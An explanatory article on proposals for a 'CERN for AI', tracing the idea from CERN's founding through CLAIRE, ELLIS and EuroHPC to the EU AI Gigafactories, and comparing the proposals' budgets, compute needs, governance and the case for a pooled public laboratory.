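# "CERN for AI" proposals and their influence on the EU's AI Gigafactories

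## What a "CERN for AI" means and where the idea came from

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed public laboratory in which several countries would pool money, computing power and scientists for research on artificial intelligence. It is named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In February 2025 the European Commission described its planned AI Gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, as "akin to a CERN for AI". Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the researchers' association that has campaigned for such a laboratory since 2018, replied that the Commission was playing with words and had set up nothing resembling one. Who is right depends partly on what made CERN work and partly on which of several different proposals the phrase refers to.

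### What CERN is

European physics was in poor shape after the Second World War, and many of its best scientists had left for the United States. A few physicists, including Niels Bohr, imagined a shared laboratory that would bring European scientists together and spread the rising cost of their equipment. According to CERN's *Origins*, Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Twelve states, including France, West Germany, the United Kingdom, Greece and Yugoslavia, signed a convention in mid-1953. CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born* dates the organisation to 29 September 1954, when French and German ratification brought the convention into force.

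The twelve states jointly bought a particle accelerator, a machine that drives particles to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. They wanted the largest in the world, and no European country was willing to pay for it alone, according to a historian of science in Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025). The founders chose accelerator physics because it had almost no military or industrial uses. Nuclear energy research would have had both, and governments would have been reluctant to share it. The convention, quoted in CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, rules out work "for military requirements" and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

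CERN builds and runs the machines, and visiting scientists from universities and research laboratories do most of the physics. Physicists make up about 10 percent of the people there, according to *Cern (European Laboratory for Particle Physics)*, an encyclopedia entry from the years before the Large Hadron Collider opened.

CERN is not an EU body, although EU politicians often cite it as a European achievement. In the 1950s it had twelve members, while the EU's predecessors had six. Shells and Pebbles found no cooperation between the two during the Cold War; formal ties date from the 1990s and early 2000s.

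### The six attributes

Hoos and Irgens credit CERN's success to six features:

1. Governments founded it by international treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and it lives on public money only.
3. Each member state sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing council.
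4. Its funding is large and long-term, because the treaty binds the members, so projects can run for decades.
5. It gathers talent, money and equipment on one physical site.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time and then go home, taking what they have learned with them.

The advocates drew up this list to argue for a new institution, so it is worth checking against CERN's record. The list follows a report that their association published in December 2025, according to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from CESAER, a group of technical universities.

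Each CERN member state does send two delegates, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Each state has one vote, and in practice the members seek near-unanimity. Scientists do also rotate through the laboratory. A presentation by CERN (2017) counted about 13,000 associated personnel who used it while keeping their link to a home institution. From the early 1960s, CERN also trained physicists and lent instruments in countries that had struggled to form a single research group in the field, so the poorer members got something in return for their contributions.

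Other items need qualifying. Despite the treaty, Yugoslavia and Spain withdrew during the 1960s for financial reasons, according to CVCE (2012), an archive on European integration. The claim about public money has also weakened since December 2025, when a group of billionaires that included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, pledged close to a billion dollars towards CERN's next machine (learnermindset, *They Divide Particles for a living*). Donors do not get a vote on the council in return, so CERN's independence may well survive. The members chose a single site and kept to it, although CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* allows for more than one laboratory. It places the seat at Geneva but lets two thirds of the members move it to another laboratory.

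Hoos and Irgens's list shows which features CERN has, but much less clearly which ones mattered, because they do not compare CERN with treaty-based projects that went badly. The historian in Shells and Pebbles asks a slightly different question, why CERN became such a powerful symbol, and gives four factors: the post-war desire for European unity, the glamour of the atom, the ideal of science without borders, and competent administration. The founders of a new project could not write the first two into its charter. *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Anna-Lena Rüland's summary of her research at University College London, reports a similar complaint from critics of the AI proposal. They called the CERN label misleading because today's politics look nothing like the conditions that produced CERN.

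### From Gary Marcus to CLAIRE

The comparison to CERN predates CLAIRE's campaign. The earliest entry in *CERN for AI*, CLAIRE's dated list of uses of the comparison, is a June 2017 report on a summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The next is a July 2017 *New York Times* essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had recently sold an AI start-up to Uber.

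Marcus thought that neither university laboratories nor companies, as they were then funded, would produce a breakthrough in AI. A machine that could really read would need advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and drawing inferences, and Marcus thought each of these would take a single university laboratory a lifetime. Companies had the resources but spent them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. In the text that Asharq Al-Awsat republished, Marcus looked "with envy" at CERN, which had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, and proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, the results of which would be a public good. OpenAI, with about 50 staff, seemed tiny to Marcus by comparison. Companies have since built machines that read very well, contrary to Marcus's forecast, but the concern about who would own such machines has held up better.

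In Europe, an organisation took up the idea in the spring of 2018. On 10 April, 25 European countries pledged to increase and coordinate their AI research funding, and two weeks later the Commission published a preliminary strategy. On 24 April, a group of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, released an open letter (ELLIS 2018) calling for a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). CLAIRE's *About* lists all three events as prompts for what came next.

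Three computer scientists launched the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) on 18 June 2018: Hoos, then at Leiden University; Irgens, then at Oslo Metropolitan University; and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They published a vision document signed by 600 AI experts. The ELLIS letter had concentrated on machine learning, but CLAIRE sought funding for every branch of AI, including older approaches based on logic and explicit reasoning. In the press release *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action* (Karger, 2018), Slusallek called CERN "an excellent model of what we plan to achieve".

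The founders' 2018 version of the CERN model differs somewhat from the later list of six. Slusallek stressed that laboratories across Europe and the world would do the core research and gain leverage from coordination. A short outline by CLAIRE did include a central hub with a very large computer centre and no permanent scientific staff, so that visitors would take knowledge home, almost exactly as in CERN's rotation. But the same outline assumed that industry would help fund the project alongside the EU and national governments, whereas Hoos and Irgens now count purely public funding among the reasons for CERN's success. CERN's reputation was also part of the attraction, and CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI* lists similar "brand recognition" as an aim.

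CLAIRE became a non-profit association under Belgian law in January 2020 and gathered more than 3,900 supporters. It later changed its name to CAIRNE because of a trademark. Rüland dates the founders' advocacy from 2017, a year before CLAIRE's launch, and identifies three tactics that worked. The founders courted members of the European Parliament, several of whom took up the idea while negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They also wrote opinion pieces and gave interviews across Europe, and they organised events for researchers, think tanks and the public. Eventually Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN".

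### Four things people mean by it

By then the phrase had spread well beyond CAIRNE. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used the label. It found that people used it for quite different aims: making Europe competitive in computing power, building a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, setting up an international institute to test AI models for safety, and jointly developing frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time.

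CAIRNE's version has a European aim. Hoos and Irgens want a research centre that restores "technological sovereignty", meaning that Europe should stop depending on AI developed elsewhere, chiefly by a few American companies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, also focuses on Europe. Its first report, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, is subtitled "The EU's seat at the table", and its later *Building CERN for AI* gives the goal as "building AI systems people can trust". But one European researcher who liked the name, in Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025), hoped that it would help citizens to adopt AI responsibly and warned against a race to train "ever-bigger models" for the sake of sovereignty.

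A public counterweight is about ownership more than geography. The idea appears in proposals from Marcus's essay to CLAIRE's demand for "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure". One European laboratory could provide both a public counterweight and sovereignty, which is probably why people rarely separate the two aims. But a government that cared only about sovereignty might do just as well to subsidise a private European company.

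Chatham House, the London policy institute, asks instead whether CERN could be a model for governing AI and tackling its risks through "depoliticized cooperation". Such an institute would mainly need access to models developed by others, and could operate with far less computing power than a laboratory that trained its own. It would be of limited use if the countries with the leading developers stayed out.

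In the most ambitious proposals, countries would build the most advanced AI together. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, describes an international project that would bring the training of frontier models into one facility, with a separate agency to monitor compliance. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed a related hope for an "international CERN equivalent" where the best minds would take the final steps towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities across the board (remarks reproduced in New Savanna, 2026).

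In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, works out one such plan in detail. Companies and countries would merge their frontier AI efforts into one civilian project. Its long lead over everyone else would let it slow down when safety required it. Brundage doubts whether the term "CERN for AI" is worth keeping, and acknowledges that it leaves open which countries would take part, whether the project would be a government agency or a non-profit, whether it would start afresh or absorb existing companies, and whether those companies would continue alongside it.

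The European proposals conflict with the frontier ones, because a new European laboratory that trained its own large models would add a competitor, while Brundage's project is meant to reduce competition. Someone can therefore support one "CERN for AI" and have good reason to oppose another. In the dispute over the Gigafactories, though, CAIRNE and the Commission are both talking about a European institution.

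### ELLIS and EuroHPC

ELLIS is a borderline case under this definition because it pools scientists and has received Commission funding, but has no treaty and no common site. Business Review (2018), relaying a report in the *Guardian*, said the 2018 letter proposed major centres in several countries, each with hundreds of staff. Leading researchers founded the ELLIS society that December (ELLIS, 2018), and it grew as a network of units inside existing institutions. A slide deck from ELLIS (2021) lists 17 units across ten European countries and Israel, then an official launch of 30 units in September 2020 and a Europe-wide doctoral programme three months later. The network calls itself a "multi-centric" laboratory.

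Its members would not call it a CERN for AI. They modeled it on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and, according to Rüland, had no interest in backing a rival for scarce EU funding. They also argued that the CERN label did not make sense for AI because computing power, unlike a collider, does not have to be in one place. Rüland notes the irony that supporters of the molecular biology laboratory had once promoted it as a CERN for biology.

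Lacking a single site does not by itself disqualify ELLIS, since CERN's own convention allows for several laboratories and Brundage's project could be physically decentralised. ELLIS falls short of the definition used here because it has no large shared facility that its members could not afford separately, and no governments bound to keep funding one. It does come close to the coordinated network that Slusallek described in 2018.

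The EU and participating states jointly fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes EuroHPC's turn towards AI through the AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with data centres, support services and specialist staff so that more companies and public researchers can develop and test AI models. An AI Gigafactory is a much larger centre, announced as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips, which a consortium would build and run with public support.

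EuroHPC pools money and machines. Like CERN, an AI Factory runs expensive equipment for outside users, a similarity the Commission's critics understate. But CERN's convention commits its members to an agreed programme of fundamental research with open results, while AI Factory users bring their own projects, many of them commercial.

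## What the proposals asked for

CLAIRE's first proposal was cheap compared with those that followed. In its 2018 outline, CLAIRE asked for at least ten years of funding, totalling about ten times the budget of a Flagship, then the EU's largest kind of research project. The EU had planned its Flagships, such as the one on graphene, at about €1 billion each over ten years. So CLAIRE wanted roughly €1 billion a year, close to what CERN spends.

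The money would pay for a central hub with a "Google-scale" data and computer centre, robotics laboratories, and test facilities for uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated scientific experiments. A network of laboratories would surround the hub, some of them acting as regional centres of excellence. These laboratories would carry out the large projects, which the hub would coordinate and scale up.

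By November 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the proposed cost had risen steeply. In *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), CLAIRE and Europe's main robotics association, euRobotics, called for €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, about €16.7 billion a year, or twelve times CERN's budget. The goal was to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to the generative AI systems built elsewhere by 2030. The proposed institution had hardly changed and was still a hub with a network around it. The two organisations compared their figure with the budgets of NASA and the Apollo programme but did not itemise it, so it is unclear what the extra money would have bought.

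*Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), by the Commission's own Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, instead recommends a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which the advisers also called a distributed "CERN for AI in research". It would help scientists in every discipline use AI, especially in fields where few do so. The advisers did not want it to have a single flagship objective, as a moonshot would.

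In *Towards a European large-scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2024), of the Brussels think tank CEPS, tried to combine these ideas and several smaller ones in a single programme. One of the smaller ideas came from CEPS (2024), which had suggested starting with a European language model that might later spin off into a CERN for AI. Renda estimated that the model would cost €10 billion and the combined programme €100–120 billion over seven years. The programme would cover everything from basic research to the use of AI in public services and deliver its main results by the end of 2034.

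CFG then published the most detailed of the five proposals, in a report in September 2024 and a blueprint in early 2025. CFG's is also the only proposal with an itemised budget.

| Proposal | What it would build | Budget | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE, 2018 | A hub with visiting scientists and a network of laboratories | About ten times a Flagship, over at least ten years | Not in the outline |
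| CLAIRE and euRobotics, 2023 | A similar hub and network | €100 billion of public money over six years | "European democratic control", with no structure given |
| Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, 2024 | A distributed institute serving all sciences | No figure | A public institute, with a separate funding council |
| Renda, 2024 | An umbrella programme, from research to deployment | €100–120 billion over seven years | Possibly a Joint Undertaking |
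| CFG, 2024–2025 | One talent hub and one to five computing campuses | €30–35 billion over the first three years | A board of member countries |

### Computing power and what it would cost

All five proposals include shared computing power, but most are vague about how much. The scientific advisers wanted "massive" capacity and expected EuroHPC to provide it. CFG's 2024 report, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, specifies 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which they thought would put Europe level with the leading private companies by 2026. Each superchip holds two AI chips, for a total of 400,000. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips at the time, most of them older and weaker.

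Juijn and colleagues wanted these machines on no more than five campuses. Chips constantly exchange data during a large training run, and spreading them across every member state would slow the work down too much. With five campuses, each would have 40,000 superchips, enough to train a model as large as those the leading companies were developing in 2024.

The report's cost estimate covers three years. The table shows the costs calculated from the assumptions in the report's footnote, alongside the figures in its chart, all in billions of euros.

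| Item | Assumption | Worked from the footnote | In the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13.00 | 13 |
| Interconnect | 28% of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks | 5.59 | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt | 6.58 | 6.5 |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour for three years | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.50 | 4.5 |
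| Other operations | A lump sum | 1.00 | 1 |
| Total | | 31.53 | 31.5 |

For the energy line, Juijn and colleagues assume that the equipment runs at 80 percent of its capacity and that the site draws 1.25 times as much electricity as the equipment uses, mainly because of cooling. The site's average draw therefore equals the equipment's draw at full capacity, 470 megawatts, or about 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours over three years. The chart shows more for energy and less for interconnect than the footnote implies, and the two differences happen to balance.

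Chips and the equipment around them make up about four fifths of the estimated total, and CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years. At the footnote's prices, staff, energy and other operations would cost about €2.1 billion a year, and replacing the superchips and interconnect every four years would add about €4.6 billion a year. A permanent institution would therefore need close to €7 billion a year, about five times CERN's budget, just to stay the same size. CFG acknowledged that the first €35 billion could not sustain the institution indefinitely, but did not estimate the funding needed afterwards.

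CFG's total is still far below the €100 billion or more in the CLAIRE–euRobotics and CEPS proposals. Renda's CEPS figure also has to cover things like data infrastructure and the deployment of AI in hospitals and government offices, so CFG's lower total does not make it better value than that proposal.

### A place for researchers

The proposals differ most on staffing. CLAIRE kept permanent scientists out of its hub to avoid taking staff from the laboratories the hub was meant to support. The 2023 proposal also relied on visiting scientists.

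Juijn and colleagues instead wanted a single talent hub. They argued that top AI researchers are too few to spread around and do better work close to one another. The hub should be in a large city with good transport and an existing AI community. The computing campuses could be elsewhere, since they mainly need land and steady, clean electricity. A well-known chief scientist would help to recruit people from industry. The pay presumably would too, since the €500,000 a year in the cost estimate is an average across all 3,000 staff.

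EDIRAS would have no central site of this kind. The advisers listed five services that it should provide:

1. large-scale computing power;
2. a lasting cloud infrastructure;
3. a store of clean, responsibly collected datasets;
4. access to specialists from different disciplines;
5. a unit for research standards and training.

Only researchers at publicly funded universities and non-profit institutes could use the proposed facilities. A companion body, the European AI in Science Council, would fund projects, and its funding should be flexible enough to respond to sudden developments abroad. The advisers had heard that many scholars, including leading AI experts, barely knew how to get access to existing facilities. If so, new buildings would leave a good part of the problem unsolved.

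Hoos objected on the day the advice came out that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". The advisers replied in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, a viewpoint in Science|Business, that they had found no consensus among scientists on this. The proposals conflict on whether an institute should gather its people in one place, although Renda considered them highly compatible. The choice affects who will want to pay for the institute.

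CFG's 2025 blueprint moves some way towards the advisers' position. It borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that gave its programme directors unusual freedom to pick projects and partners. Directors with similar freedom would coordinate teams at universities and companies across Europe. The central hub would keep sensitive research and projects that need one team to stay together for years, such as scaling up a large model. CFG noted that this would let more member countries host some of the research. That matters politically because only one country can host the hub.

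### Trustworthy AI and research in the public interest

Most of these documents use "trustworthy" in a fairly precise sense. In 2019, an expert group convened by the Commission defined trustworthy AI as AI that complies with the law, respects ethical principles, and is technically and socially robust. The group broke this down into seven requirements. CLAIRE and euRobotics promised systems that would meet all seven, and Renda used the same definition.

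Renda also complained that the existing proposals said very little about which technical advances would make AI trustworthy. The criticism is fair to the moonshot proposal, which has a goal and a budget but no research agenda. Juijn and colleagues went further two months after Renda's paper. They treated trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem and proposed 3 to 10 research programmes running in parallel, on the understanding that some would fail. They gave four examples:

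- Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit logical rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, which solves geometry problems, works in this way.
- Safety by design aims for mathematical proof that a system cannot act outside set limits. ARIA, a British research agency, had put £59 million into this approach.
- "Bounded" systems would imitate human reasoning, so that their behaviour is easier to predict.
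- Mechanistic interpretability looks for the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour. Researchers can then alter those patterns, for instance to make the model's answers more honest.

Juijn and colleagues did not think Europe could beat American companies by using the same methods, and wanted it to try neglected ones. But they also allowed the laboratory to train large general-purpose models, partly to earn money and partly to gain experience. Training such models could easily take up most of the laboratory's computing capacity. To guard against this, the 2025 blueprint reserves at least 25 percent of computing and staff spending for foundational research, such as interpretability. The remainder would go to scaling up promising methods, to applications such as cybersecurity and the management of renewable power grids, and to hardware. Up to three quarters of this spending could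 therefore go to work other than the basic science of trustworthy AI, even though that science is the institution's main purpose.

The case for public research went beyond safety. In CLAIRE's June 2023 statement *AI made in Europe*, Hoos and Irgens recalled the 1990s, when the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome. Governments ran a large public project so that the knowledge would not belong to one firm, and CLAIRE wanted the same for AI. The scientific advisers had more specific uses in mind, including personalised health, advanced materials and a digital model of the Earth. They also asked for a unit to watch for harm to science itself, such as results that nobody can reproduce.

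Open science is harder to reconcile with CFG's concern about misuse. Juijn and colleagues divided the laboratory into two security tiers, using a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Most research would be done in an open tier at levels 1 and 2, which should stop amateurs and opportunistic criminals. The other tier, at levels 3 and 4, would protect models above certain danger thresholds, some defensive technologies, and a unit that assesses AI risks and warns governments. These levels are meant to withstand organised cybercrime and most operations by capable states.

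Under the blueprint, the laboratory would at first publish its models openly, as CERN publishes its results. If it judged models too dangerous to publish, it would license them to vetted companies. In extreme cases, it would keep them on its own computers and give customers only remote access.

### Governance and funding

CLAIRE and euRobotics wanted AI infrastructure under democratic control but did not say who would vote on what. Renda mentioned several possible legal forms without choosing one, and suggested separating a broad governing body from a small leadership free to take risks.

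CFG's blueprint recommends a Joint Undertaking, which the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking, such as EuroHPC, is a separate body under EU law for research funded jointly by public and private partners. CFG had asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six models, including those of CERN, a treaty organisation, and the European Research Council. A Joint Undertaking can accept money from companies, sell products, admit countries outside the EU and set its own salaries. It is also quick to create. EuroHPC started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas CFG expected a treaty organisation to take years.

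The freedom over salaries may be less useful in practice. According to auditors whom CFG quotes, EuroHPC chose to adopt restrictive hiring rules and had only 36 staff after its 2023 recruitment round. CFG said the new body must not repeat the mistake. CFG's proposal also gave up a founding treaty for speed, though Hoos and Irgens put such a treaty first on their list of what made CERN work.

A board with one political representative from each member country would have the final say. It would appoint the executive director, admit new members and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models. A country's votes would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The Commission might get a seat with a tie-breaking vote. At CERN, by contrast, votes do not depend on contributions, and scientists sit on the council. CFG deliberately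 left scientists off the board, reasoning that AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence.

Scientists would advise through expert boards. One would audit whether the work still served the mission, and another would examine plans to scale up or release models. Companies could also advise, but not vote. The executive director would run the laboratory day to day without government interference. CFG also wanted a plan, agreed in advance, to tighten oversight once AI reached certain levels of capability.

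The founding members would be countries from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later as partial members, with access only to the less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission.

The EU, national governments and companies would have to make firm commitments for most of the initial €30–35 billion. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to take that much from the existing EU budget. They considered joint borrowing, as the EU had done during the pandemic, or pooling money from the Commission, member states and companies. The blueprint adds smaller and less certain sources of income, such as licensing models and renting out spare computing time. Companies could also pay for specific programmes in return for part of the intellectual property.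 Hoos and Irgens, who count independence from industry among CERN's strengths, would find this part of the design hard to accept.

Members would share the benefits through a kind of shareholder system. Juijn and colleagues wanted it to favour smaller countries while encouraging larger ones to invest more. They did not specify a formula for dividing the benefits, though these two aims are in tension.

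### The calls of 2026

In 2026 the idea attracted new supporters, though not all of them asked for a laboratory. Giorgio Parisi, an Italian physicist and Nobel laureate, called for a European public centre for AI.

In September, Margrethe Vestager, the economist Philippe Aghion and others published a *Transformative AI Strategy* for Europe. Vestager had helped to commission the advice that led to EDIRAS when she was a Commission vice-president. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the strategy's headline target is for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5 percent. The group also wants an alliance of willing member states to exploit Europe's strengths in the AI supply chain, especially the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Europe could meet the capacity target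 entirely with private data centres, so the target is not a call for a CERN for AI.

The54's open letter of 15 October, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), comes closer. Its 59 signatories, leaders from science, technology and business, ask for flagship European institutions devoted entirely to AI. These should be independent and base their governance on scientific excellence, and the EU and its member states should fund them jointly for the long term. Much of this resembles what CLAIRE asks for. But the signatories want several institutions, modelled on the ELLIS Institutes, so they side with ELLIS, which never liked the CERN label. Like CFG, they also want close collaboration with European technology companies.

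The 54 signatories asked for a dedicated allocation for AI in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, divided between the planned European Competitiveness Fund and the next research programme, but did not say how much the institutions would cost. They warned that anything left out of that budget would have to wait until 2035.

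## The case for a pooled laboratory and the objections to it

Most arguments for a CERN for AI rely on some of the same five premises:

1. Competitive AI research costs more than any single European state or company can pay.
2. AI is enough like particle physics for CERN's model to work.
3. Concentrating people and machines works better than spreading them out.
4. A public laboratory would do safety research that companies neglect.
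5. Europe needs frontier models of its own.

The proposals combine these premises in different ways, so a weak premise damages some versions and leaves others alone.

### What competitive research costs

In 2024, Juijn and colleagues judged the investment too large for any single European government or company. They based this mostly on American spending. The Commission had announced €800 million for new AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter. They also expected training runs to keep growing. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ calculations to train, and that the largest computer then planned for 2028–2030 could train models with 10,000 to 100,000 times as many.

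Training runs have grown much less than that so far. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, credited better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A reply adds that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

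This is surprisingly little machine time. One of the superchips in CFG's design can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a cluster achieves 40 percent of that, one of CFG's five campuses, with 40,000 superchips, would need

10²⁶ ÷ (40,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. At the prices in CFG's budget, and assuming that the laboratory replaces everything after four years, those two weeks would cost roughly €50 million. Many European governments could afford that, and so could some companies.

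But the final training run is a small part of the cost. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. In the third quarter, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Similarly, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. CFG was therefore right about the cost, although more of the money goes to experiments than to large training runs. Its own budget of about €10.5 billion a year on average now looks small, as it is not much more than Anthropic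 spends in a quarter.

A smaller laboratory might be able to make up for having less computing power with better ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant computing power to develop, the amount required doubled each year. Even so, Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that many useful ideas can still be found with little computing power.

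Algorithmic improvements may be less useful to a laboratory with small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91 percent of the estimated efficiency gains to two changes that help most in large training runs, according to a summary in *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

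Europe would have to pool its money to lead in AI, but probably not to stay a year or two behind, because following is far cheaper than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, matching a €50 million training run would cost about €3 million or less a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours despite restrictions on its access to the best chips, according to Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Barcelona, has 4,480 chips of similar power and could have done this in about four weeks.

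### How far AI resembles particle physics

A laboratory for AI would compete with companies for chips and staff, whereas CERN had no commercial rivals because there is no market for particle collisions. Brundage, whose plan would merge the leading companies' efforts into one international project, suggests that companies might prefer joining to harsh regulation or nationalisation, and that chipmakers would gain a large customer. But these incentives depend on the American government taking part. A purely European laboratory could offer American companies much less, and would probably have to compete with them.

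An AI laboratory would also differ from CERN in its secrecy. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results, whereas AI companies guard their methods, and many people would want a public laboratory to keep dangerous methods secret too. Brundage suggests dividing the staff so that no one person knows all the project's algorithmic secrets, which would limit the damage from a leak. He admits that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

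Strategic concerns may also have shaped the real CERN. In a blog post on its founding, Konrad Seifert gives much of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had turned down a post in Chicago because the secrecy there shocked him. But Seifert also argues that the United States backed the laboratory to tie West Germany to its neighbours and, because the laboratory had no reactors, to draw effort away from European nuclear weapons. These motives are uncertain, since Seifert calls the account a patchwork of inferences from 20 hours of research. If the account is right, CERN had a powerful sponsor whose support a European laboratory set up to reduce dependence on America could hardly expect.

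Speed is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy CERN's founding treaty. By Seifert's count, the twelve states took almost four and a half years to go from the first speech to full ratification. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, the record would rise about 200-fold in four and a half years, and the treaty's original budget would be badly out of date. In the ten months it took to set up EuroHPC, the record would rise less than threefold.

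AI chips also need replacing far more often than accelerators. CERN's Proton Synchrotron first ran in 1959 and is still part of its chain of accelerators, but CFG expects an AI chip to last four years. A laboratory that had to replace its main equipment so often would need secure long-term funding even more than CERN does. A treaty could provide that security but would take longer to set up. One compromise would be to start quickly under EU law and negotiate binding contributions later, but governments could then leave before paying to replace the first chips.

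CERN's model suits AI research that companies do not compete over, such as basic science and shared tools, but is rather poorly suited to a race to build commercial models.

### One site or many

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on a single model. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips must combine these adjustments before starting the next step. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, they exchange about a terabyte of data per step, over many thousands of steps. A long-distance line that carries a trillion bits a second would take eight seconds for each exchange, during which expensive chips might sit idle. Large models are also too big for one chip, so they are split across groups of chips that pass results back and forth many times within a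 step, which requires even faster connections.

This is why CFG's design allows at most five campuses. Juijn and colleagues expected governments to push for more, because each would want a share and because it is hard to find enough clean electricity in only a few places.

The 2026 figures weaken the case for that limit. If the EU divided CFG's 200,000 superchips equally among its 27 members, each would have about 7,400. On the same assumptions as before, one national site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11 weeks without exchanging data with the others. Much of the work consists of separate experiments, which can run at different sites. Concentrating the chips would matter more if training runs grew as large as CFG expected, or if Europe wanted to finish them as quickly as its rivals do.

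Dividing the money among unrelated projects does more harm. In a 2023 article, Hoos and Irgens complained that the Commission in effect returned its AI funds to member states through many modest investments, barely coordinated with national programmes. CFG gives the example of ALT-EDIC, in which 16 countries had less than €100 million between them to train language models in their own languages. A common research plan would address this problem even if the computers stayed in several countries.

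Governments have good reasons to want those sites. A minister who asks taxpayers for billions can point to local jobs and a computer that local universities use. Several sites also draw on different electricity grids, and an accident at one does not stop all the work. A single site in a rich capital might pull researchers away from poorer member states whose taxes had helped pay for it.

The evidence for concentrating researchers is a little better. San Francisco receives 17 percent of the world's venture capital for AI, more than twice the EU's share, according to CFG. About 71 percent of the AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13 percent leave for the United States. Seifert argues that people think better in clusters and that Europe scatters its best minds. But San Francisco also has investors and many competing employers, so a researcher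 who dislikes one job can find another without moving. One public institute would not create these, which supports CFG's advice to put the hub in a city that already has an AI community.

### Safety research or another competitor

CFG argues for public research on AI safety on the grounds that most companies cannot afford to back an approach that may well fail, so they copy one another and follow the easiest path.

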